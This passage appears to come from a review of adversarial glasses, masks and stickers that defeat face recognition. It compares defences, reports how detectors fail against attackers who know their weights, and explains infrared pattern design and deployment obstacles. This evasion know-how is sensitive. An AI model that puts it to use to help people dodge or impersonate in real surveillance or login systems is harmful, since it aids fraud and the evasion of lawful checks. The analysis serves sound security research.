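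Part of the difference comes from what counts as success. To dodge a closed-set system, the wearer has to make one of the other 99 people score higher than she does. To dodge an open-set system, she only has to fall below the match threshold, which Tong and colleagues set at a strict one false acceptance in a thousand. A strict threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. When attackers lacked full access to the open-set systems, wearable patterns in most cases impersonated the chosen person less than 10% of the time.

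The FACESEC team retrained only closed-set systems with DOA. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath had already tried adversarial training on an open-set system in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020). Their network learns from pairs of pictures, and they noticed that such a network can rely on differences unrelated to identity. If Alice looks left in one picture and Bob looks right in the other, the network can tell them apart by the direction of their heads and learn little about their faces.

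So they used a second network to generate a picture of Alice with Bob's pose, hair and background. The recognition network $F$, which produces the embeddings, then minimizes

$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2+\max\big\{m-\|F(t)-F(u)\|^2,\;0\big\}$$

where $x$ is a real photograph of Alice, $y$ is a generated copy of it, $t$ is a real photograph of Bob, and $u$ is the generated picture of Alice in Bob's pose. The first term pulls the two pictures of Alice together. The second pushes Bob away from her until their squared distance reaches the margin $m$, which the team set to 10. At a squared distance of 4 the second term adds 6 to the error, and at 12 it adds nothing.

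During training, the program adds adversarial patches to the real photographs at random positions. Without the generated pictures, the network did well on its training photographs but badly on new ones, even though the patch positions were random.

The team compared the method with a version of DOA adapted to open-set recognition, using 27 people whom neither network had seen in training. The attacker had full access to the networks, and the pasted glasses covered only 2.6% of the image, less than half the share that the 2016 glasses covered.

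| Measure | Generated pairs | DOA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, ranking score | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Impersonation with glasses, ranking score | 0.868 | 0.843 |
| Dodging attacks detected | 25.2% | 19.8% |

The ranking score is the chance that the network rates a genuine pair of pictures as more alike than an impostor's pair. A perfect network scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. By this measure, both methods kept much of their ability to tell an impostor in glasses from the real person. Neither did much against dodging. At a false positive rate of 5%, about three quarters of dodging attacks succeeded against the better method and four fifths against DOA.

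The advantage of the generated pairs is small for a test with 27 people. Arvinte and colleagues also present their method as faster to train, taking 11 hours against 25 for DOA. But the 11 hours exclude about 14 hours for training the picture generator, so a first network takes about 25 hours in total, the same as DOA.

Adversarially trained models for open-set systems have since become easier to obtain. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes RobFR, a library of ready-made face recognition models that includes several trained by standard adversarial methods. The paper reports that such training is effective against attacks that make small changes to an image. But the same kind of training left the ten-person network with under 40% accuracy against glasses, so this result is weak evidence that the RobFR models would resist them.

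### Looking for the pattern

An operator can add a separate network that rejects images with suspicious patterns, instead of making the recognition network more robust. Sharif and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can train glasses to fool both networks. Xie and colleagues later tried to make this attack harder by splitting the image into pieces.

One defense picks two random points and draws a horizontal and a vertical line through each, dividing the face into nine pieces of different sizes. It enlarges each piece and runs it through a small network. If the network detects part of an attack in any piece, the system rejects the whole image. Suppose the glasses cross four pieces and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one past the network. If the chances were independent, all four would pass only 66% of the time. The attacker also can't tune the pattern to a fixed set of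 pieces, because the lines move each time.

The team trained the detector on attacks against ArcFace and tested it on 1,052 pasted pairs of glasses, half for dodging and half for impersonation. The table shows how many pairs it missed, alongside the results for a detector that examines the whole image and one that divides the image into nine equal pieces. The middle row covers three versions of each detector.

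| What the attacker knows | Whole image | Equal pieces | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recognition network only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also how the detector works | 3.3–18.5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.6% |
| Also the detector's weights | 99.1% | 68.6% | 36.5% |

Random pieces helped a great deal, but the detector still let through more than a third of the attacks when the attacker had its weights, and the figure was 59% for stickers on a hat. Designing the glasses to fool the detector also made them only slightly less effective against face recognition. The average similarity between the wearer and her own photograph was 0.22 with these glasses, compared with 0.20 for glasses designed without considering the detector.

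The 36.5% may also be too low. The researchers set how much the attacker prioritized fooling the detector to 0.001. In a separate test, with an attacker who knew how the detector worked but not its weights, they raised this setting to 0.1, and the share of glasses the detector missed rose from 0.6% to 9.1%. They didn't report the same test for an attacker who knew the weights.

RADAP is designed to remove the adversarial pattern and recognise the person from the rest of the face. One network marks the pixels that seem to belong to an attack, and the program blanks them out. The recognition network was trained on faces with randomly shaped areas blanked out, so it can often recognise a face without the missing parts.

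When the attacker knew about the network that marks pixels and designed the glasses to fool it too, accuracy on the 100-person system fell from 91% to 16%. The team therefore added a cruder step that divides the image into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blanks out any square in which the network has marked more than 14 of the 196 pixels. To keep the part of the pattern that falls in a square, the attacker now has to prevent the network from marking more than about 7% of that square's pixels.

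The next table gives accuracy on this system when the attacker knows the defence. It includes PatchCleanser, a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DOA | 80% | 3% | 25% | 1% |
| PatchCleanser | 93% | 5% | 63% | 0% |
| RADAP without the squares | 94% | 16% | 72% | 5% |
| RADAP with the squares | 94% | 83% | 91% | 82% |

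An accuracy of 83% against glasses is impressive, particularly with 100 people instead of ten, but I would treat it with some caution. The step that fills the squares is a yes-or-no rule, which gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Liu and colleagues replaced another yes-or-no step, the marking of pixels, with a smooth curve so that their attack could get past it, much as Sharif's team had done with the Viola–Jones detector. Liu's team doesn't describe a replacement for the squares step, and an attacker who built one might do better. Their attack also changed each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the FACESEC glasses could take any colour.

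The team also tested RADAP on five open-set systems without retraining the network that marks pixels. At a threshold that lets in one impostor in a thousand, the systems still accepted between 73% and 98% of genuine pairs when the person wore pasted dodging glasses. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. On the closed-set system, the score for the version without squares fell from 91% to 16% when the attacker did know.

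Other defences repaint the suspicious area instead of blanking it out. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes one called DIFFender, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. The generator restores ordinary parts of the picture well but adversarial patches poorly, so comparing several restored versions reveals where the patch is. The program then paints over that area. This seems riskier for faces than for most pictures, since the generator would have to make up the area around the eyes, and the recognition result would depend partly on invented features. Kilany and Mahfouz mention a more general precaution: cleaning only the images that look attacked, so that other people aren't falsely rejected because of the cleaning.

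### Guarantees

All the defences described so far could fail against a cleverer attack than the one their designers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on a given image.

PatchCleanser gets its proof by covering parts of the picture with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one will completely hide any patch up to a certain size. Suppose there are 36 masks and Alice wears a small adversarial sticker. The program runs the network 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer. If some differ from the majority, it takes each masked picture that gave a different answer and adds a second mask in every possible position. If the answer for one of those pictures stays the same under every second mask, the program accepts it, because the first mask had probably hidden the sticker.

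The guarantee holds if the network would recognise Alice's unaltered photograph under every pair of masks. One mask in the set always hides the sticker, and with that mask in place the answer is "Alice" wherever the second mask goes. If the first mask leaves the sticker visible and the network gives a wrong answer, at least one choice of second mask will hide the sticker and change the answer to "Alice". The method needs extra computing time because 36 masks form 630 different pairs.

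This method works poorly against glasses because they stretch across most of the face, and a mask large enough to hide the whole frame also hides the eyes and eyebrows. The network then fails to recognise Alice under some pairs of masks, so the guarantee no longer holds. In Liu's test, PatchCleanser kept 63% accuracy against stickers but only 5% against glasses, and no more than about 2% on three other networks.

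Wang and colleagues write that certified defences "have not been extensively applied in FR tasks", and suggest this may be because the networks and facial images are complex. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* mentions a certified face recognition model, but the model's proof, like that of randomized smoothing, covers only image changes up to a certain size, and a coloured frame is a very large change.

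### From pasted glasses to printed ones

The tests of DOA, the generated pairs, the random pieces, RADAP and PatchCleanser all used glasses pasted into digital photographs. In these tests, nobody wore a printed pair in front of a protected system.

For adversarial training, this probably makes the results cautious, because a pasted pattern is usually harder to resist than a worn one.

The argument is weaker for defences that look for a pattern. A printer dulls the colours and a camera blurs the edges, and either change could make the glasses harder to detect as well as less effective. Xie's detector and RADAP were both trained on crisp digital patterns. If a printed pair still fools the recognition network but no longer resembles the training examples, it might evade a detector that catches the pasted version. Training a detector on pasted glasses and testing it on worn ones would show whether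 this happens.

These tests also didn't include harmless patterned glasses. Xie's detector accepted between 98.7% and 100% of ordinary photographs in the main experiments, but these were standard pictures of celebrities, and the team didn't paste ordinary patterned frames onto any of them. A detector that had learned to reject all boldly patterned glasses would have scored just as well.

### The price for everyone else

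Almost no one who passes a camera is attacking it, so a small loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs can cause more trouble than the attacks do. In Liu's test, DOA lowered that accuracy from 89% to 80%. With a thousand people at a door, the system would make about 200 mistakes instead of 106. Training on faint noise had left the ten-person network with an accuracy below 70% on ordinary photographs.

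A detector has a similar drawback because it raises false alarms. When Xie's team trained theirs on randomly shaped patterns, so that it would recognise more than glasses and hats, it wrongly rejected 4.4% of ordinary photographs in one collection and 0.2% in another. At the higher rate, an airport with 50,000 passengers a day would mistakenly stop 2,200 of them.

A defence doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. RADAP raised it from 89% to 94%, because training on faces with holes in them also made the network better at recognising complete ones. An operator could adopt that part of the training for this improvement alone, but would need the rest of the method to resist adversarial glasses. With that part alone, the network's accuracy against the glasses was still zero.

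## What must a wearer get past in a deployed system?

A wearer can fail even if the operator has no defence against adversarial patterns. In most laboratory tests, the researchers choose the network, camera, lighting and number of photographs, but in a deployed system the operator chooses them, and the wearer often doesn't know what they are.

### An unknown network that can change

British police forces use face recognition software from several companies. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NEC's for live recognition, while Essex Police use Corsight's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The Police National Database uses Cognitec's, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2025). The laboratory has also tested Idemia's software, which the Home Office plans to use in a new national matching service.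 A campaign group pointed out that Essex Police had mistakenly taken their match threshold from tests of NEC's software, although they use Corsight's.

A wearer who knows which product a system uses can still fail if the company has updated it. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif computed glasses to fool a network called LightCNN, then tried them on a further-trained version. In digital images, every dodging attempt still worked. When people wore the glasses, dodging succeeded in 43% of photographs and impersonation in 33%, compared with more than 90% for both on the original network.

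An operator can also keep the network and change the images it receives. Zolfi and colleagues took their corridor videos of people wearing the adversarial fabric mask and digitally drew a plain blue mask over the fabric one. The share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer rose from 5.7% to 57.3%, slightly above the share for people who wore a real blue mask.

### Distance, angle and light

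A camera may capture the wearer from far away, from above or in profile, and in the eyeglass tests some patterns weakened as the head turned. But these conditions also make recognition harder, so operators try to avoid them. *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), from the US forensic science committee OSAC, recommends mounting cameras 1.83 to 2.44 metres above the ground, much lower than most security cameras. It also suggests attracting people's gaze with a screen that shows their own image or a talking avatar. These measures produce fairly close, frontal pictures, the kind most adversarial patterns are designed for.

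The committee says that software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. These are about 64 millimetres apart, so at 80 pixels, each millimetre of the face covers 1.25 pixels and a rim 10 millimetres thick is about 12 pixels wide. At 20 pixels, the same rim would be only three pixels wide and most of its pattern would disappear, but the face would also be hard to recognise.

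Conditions still vary from day to day. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of about 400 volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold used in some police deployments, the software recognised them on 89% of passes overall, with daily rates from 84% in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. The volunteers weren't trying to hide, although some wore sunhats and sunglasses.

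### Every frame is another chance

A video camera takes many pictures of each passer-by. If a pattern dodges recognition in a share $q$ of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of dodging all $n$ frames is

$$P(\text{never recognised})=q^n$$

The 2019 glasses dodged recognition in 97% of frames on average, and the team tested about 75 frames per attempt. Since $0.97^{75}\approx0.10$, the wearer would go unrecognized in all 75 frames only about 10% of the time. A pattern that works in half of all frames would have about a 0.1% chance of dodging recognition in ten frames in a row.

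Real frames aren't independent, because the wearer's face, glasses and surroundings hardly change from one frame to the next. In the 2019 tests by Sharif and colleagues, seven of the 12 dodging attempts fooled the network in every frame. If the frames were independent, about one would have. The infrared tests by Cohen and Sharif show the same clustering. They made 18 impersonation attempts with ten photographs each, and 78% of the photographs succeeded. If the photographs were independent, one or two attempts would have succeeded in all ten, but 12 did, and two failed in all ten. Part of this clustering arises because some wearers and targets are easier than others. A pair of glasses tends to work throughout an encounter or fail throughout it, so the 10% and 0.1% figures understate the wearer's chances.

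A wearer's chance of escaping recognition also depends on how the operator combines frames. Zolfi and colleagues required seven matches in ten frames. Under that rule, a pattern that prevents a match in half of all frames would escape any given set of ten independent frames about 83% of the time, compared with 0.1% if one match were enough.

Under that rule, however, clustering of recognisable frames can hurt the wearer. People wearing a mask with a picture of a woman's lower face were recognisable in 28% of frames. If each frame were independent, the chance of seven recognitions in a given set of ten would be below 1%, yet the system identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers. A walk down a long corridor contains many overlapping sets of ten, which raises the chance. The recognisable frames probably also came in runs, perhaps when the wearer was close to the camera and facing it.

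The same calculation applies to several cameras. Their results are closer to independent, because cameras in different streets see the wearer at different angles and in different light, and may run different software. If a pattern has a 90% chance of getting past each of ten cameras, it gets past all of them about 35% of the time.

An impersonator at a door may need to fool the system in only one frame. If the chance of this is $p$ in each of $n$ independent frames, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. Bhagavatula's 2019 glasses made the network identify her as Daniel Radcliffe in only 3% of frames, but over 75 independent frames that would give her a 90% chance of getting in. This figure is too high because real frames are not independent, which also made the dodger's figure too low. None of her frames met the stricter threshold that a cautious operator would set.

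### Longer lists and human operators

Adding strangers to a watchlist doesn't make Alice's own photograph a better match for her, so it does little to stop her dodging. The National Physical Laboratory gives the same 89% recognition rate for lists of 1,800 and 18,000 people, but it scaled both results from a list of 180,000, assuming the rate would hardly change. The longer list increases false alerts from about one in 57,000 passers-by to one in 5,700. A pattern that moves Alice's embedding away from her photograph could move it towards a stranger's, and a longer list contains more strangers. If she isn't on the list, wearing the pattern can only create a risk of an alert.

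A list can also hold several photographs of Alice, and she has to avoid matching any of them. The operator can prepare for disguises by adding digitally masked versions of those photographs. When Zolfi and colleagues added such versions to each person's stored embedding, its average similarity to the same person in a blue mask rose from 0.40 to 0.55.

If the system picks the best match, each person added to the gallery is someone else it could match an impersonator to instead of the target. In Cohen and Sharif's digital tests, impersonation succeeded 99% of the time with ten people in the gallery, 95% with 100 and 91% with the full gallery of about 360. Their physical tests showed no such trend but involved only three wearers.

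Human operators make impersonation harder still. The Home Office says "No decisions will be made by the algorithm" in its planned police search service. For live recognition, OSAC recommends showing an operator the face from the video beside the matching watchlist photograph, preferably with the full video frame. An operator who sees both pictures will not mistake Bauer for Milla Jovovich, even if the software does.

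This review does little against dodging, because the operator sees only alerts and a successful dodge doesn't cause one. OSAC recommends that the system immediately delete the data of people who don't match. A guard watching passers-by could notice strange glasses, and someone could search the original video again if the operator keeps it.

### Patterns made for one wearer

Most adversarial glasses must be computed from photographs of the wearer. For their infrared version, Cohen and Sharif took 20 photographs of each wearer in a dark room, which requires equipment most people don't own.

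Face mask patterns are much easier to share between wearers than glasses patterns. Tong and colleagues computed a single simulated mask pattern for each group of 20 face images, which defeated their closed-set systems 56% to 91% of the time. Glasses patterns shared in the same way almost never worked on the largest of those systems. Zolfi and colleagues found that a mask pattern computed only on men's faces also worked on women's, lowering the women's average similarity to their stored embeddings to 0.10. A pattern computed on women's faces lowered the men's average to 0.15.

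Sharing a pattern makes it cheaper but also gives the operator a fixed design to look for. Zolfi and colleagues note that individually made masks are harder to detect because each has a different pattern.

### Checking for a live face

Some systems add presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection or anti-spoofing, which checks that the camera sees a live, undisguised face. It is usually meant to catch photographs, screens and masks. Texture checks detect signs of printing or the grid of a screen. Depth checks measure the shape of the face, since a flat photograph has no protruding nose. Motion checks detect blinking or require the person to turn her head. Infrared checks work because skin, paper and screens look different in infrared light.

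Printed glasses may get past many liveness checks because most of the picture still shows a live face. The wearer blinks, her nose sticks out and her cheeks reflect infrared light as skin does. A check would have to examine the frames to find the printed paper. However, Wei and colleagues describe flat accessories as vulnerable to anti-spoofing systems, and give this as a reason for the move to three-dimensional designs. The main tests of worn glasses don't show whether the glasses would pass, because Sharif's teams gave the photographs directly to recognition networks without any liveness check.

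The evidence on 3D-printed masks is better, since the partial masks made by Yang and colleagues passed four commercial anti-spoofing services in most trials. Wei and colleagues say the field still lacks standard tests that combine multi-angle video, colour, infrared and depth cameras, and liveness checks in varied surroundings. Without such tests, results from one device are a poor guide to how another will perform.

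Hu, Wang and Chang, in *Red Bleed*, demonstrated an infrared presentation attack on a widely used commercial face login system. Infrared cameras had seemed to offer strong protection against screens because people assumed that no ordinary commercial display could readily show a convincing infrared video of a face. The attacker doesn't wear a pattern, but the result is a reason not to rely on an infrared camera alone.

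### Can an infrared camera see the pattern?

An infrared camera records brightness but not colour, and two inks that look different to people can look the same in its images. The bright patterns of the 2016 glasses would probably fade or disappear, but an attacker can design a pattern for infrared instead.

Cohen and Sharif tried to keep their pattern within the shades of grey their printer could produce. To find these, they printed a scale of greys from 0 to 255 and photographed it with a near-infrared camera. The printer could produce values from about 40 to 180, a wider range than it could with colours. They penalised each pixel by its distance outside 40 to 180, so a pixel at 200 added 20 to the penalty and a pixel at 100 added nothing. They also brightened the finished pattern by 40 steps before printing it, because the greys came out darker than requested.

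The networks compared an infrared picture of the wearer with a gallery of ordinary photographs and chose the person with the most similar embedding. For impersonation, it wasn't enough for the target to win narrowly, because printing might reverse the result. The researchers therefore added a penalty for every competitor who came close:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\max\big(s_c-s_t+0.2,\;0\big)$$

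Here $k$ is the number of people in the gallery, $s_t$ is the wearer's similarity to the target, and $s_c$ is her similarity to person $c$. If the target scores 0.50, a competitor at 0.45 adds 0.15 to the sum and one at 0.25 adds nothing. In digital images, the full method, which also pushed the wearer away from her own identity, raised impersonation success from 84% to 91%.

Three people wore the printed patterns on 3D-printed frames in a dark room lit by infrared lamps. The attackers had full access to each network, and the table shows their success over 30 photographs per network and goal.

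| Network | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 93% | 100% |
| LightCNN with further training, full gallery | 100% | 97% |
| The same, 100 people | 100% | 67% |
| The same, 10 people | 100% | 77% |
| The same, full gallery, trained with DOA | 97% | 37% |
| ResNeSt | 100% | 90% |

The row for DOA, the rectangle-based training described earlier, comes from a rare test of that defence against worn glasses. DOA barely affected dodging. It reduced impersonation, but the 37% success rate is an average of three attempts, of which one worked in all ten photographs, one worked in a single photograph and one never worked.

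These results are evidence against the claim that infrared cameras can't see printed patterns, but they are weaker evidence about products such as Face ID and Windows Hello. The tested networks had no liveness checks. They also had no match threshold, so an impersonation succeeded whenever the target scored highest. The glasses also transferred poorly between networks of different designs. Patterns computed on the three full-gallery LightCNN versions let wearers evade recognition by ResNeSt in at most 13% of photographs and never let them impersonate a target.

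### Streets, phones and border gates

The importance of each obstacle depends on where the camera is and what the wearer wants.

| | Street watchlist | Phone | Staffed border gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal | Avoid matching her own photograph | Match the owner | Match the photograph in a passport |
| Successes needed | At every camera | One | One |
| Who controls light and distance | Operator, in part | Attacker | Operator |
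| Who may notice the disguise | Passers-by and guards | Possibly nobody | Border officers |

On the street, a pattern may well get a wearer past one camera, but staying unrecognised for a month is much harder. She also gets no feedback on whether the pattern works. If no officer approaches her, it may have worked, or she may never have been on the watchlist.

A thief with a stolen phone can choose the lighting, hold still and wear something conspicuous in private, and she may be able to practise on another phone of the same model. Sharif and colleagues also note that being inconspicuous matters at a monitored airport but may not matter when unlocking a phone. But the thief has to impersonate one particular person, probably at a strict match threshold and in front of an infrared camera. If the phone locks after a few failures, she also can't rely on repeated attempts.

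A border gate is probably the worst place to use printed glasses. A traveller who matches no one doesn't get through, so dodging recognition achieves nothing. She has to match a specific passport photograph under the operator's lighting, with staff nearby who can ask her to take off her glasses. Cohen and Sharif recommend this kind of human supervision as something operators could adopt immediately, though they call it relatively expensive. A shirt with a printed face needs no computed pattern, but Ibsen and colleagues showed that software can often detect it.

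### Has anyone used one outside research?

There appears to be no documented case of someone using a computed pattern to defeat a working face recognition system outside a test or demonstration. Wang and colleagues' survey includes four studies on working devices, covering phone unlocking and apps such as Alipay, but all four were researchers' own experiments. Swearingen's drive past a Flock camera was also a demonstration, and it involved a car rather than a face.

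The closest thing to an official record may be Microsoft's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. It describes Windows Hello as having "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations" that could let an attacker fool it. But the entry concerns the flaw Hu and colleagues reported after their infrared attack, and isn't evidence that criminals had used the attack or that anyone had worn a pattern.

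The lack of known cases is weak evidence that dodging is rare, because when a dodge works, the system raises no alert, the operator has nothing to investigate and the wearer has little reason to announce it. Some of noRecognition's backers may already be walking past cameras in computed patterns without anyone recording the result. Successful impersonation is more likely to leave evidence, such as an emptied bank account or a traveller with the wrong passport. The lack of known cases is therefore somewhat better evidence that impersonation with these patterns is rare, although a victim might never learn how the attacker got in.
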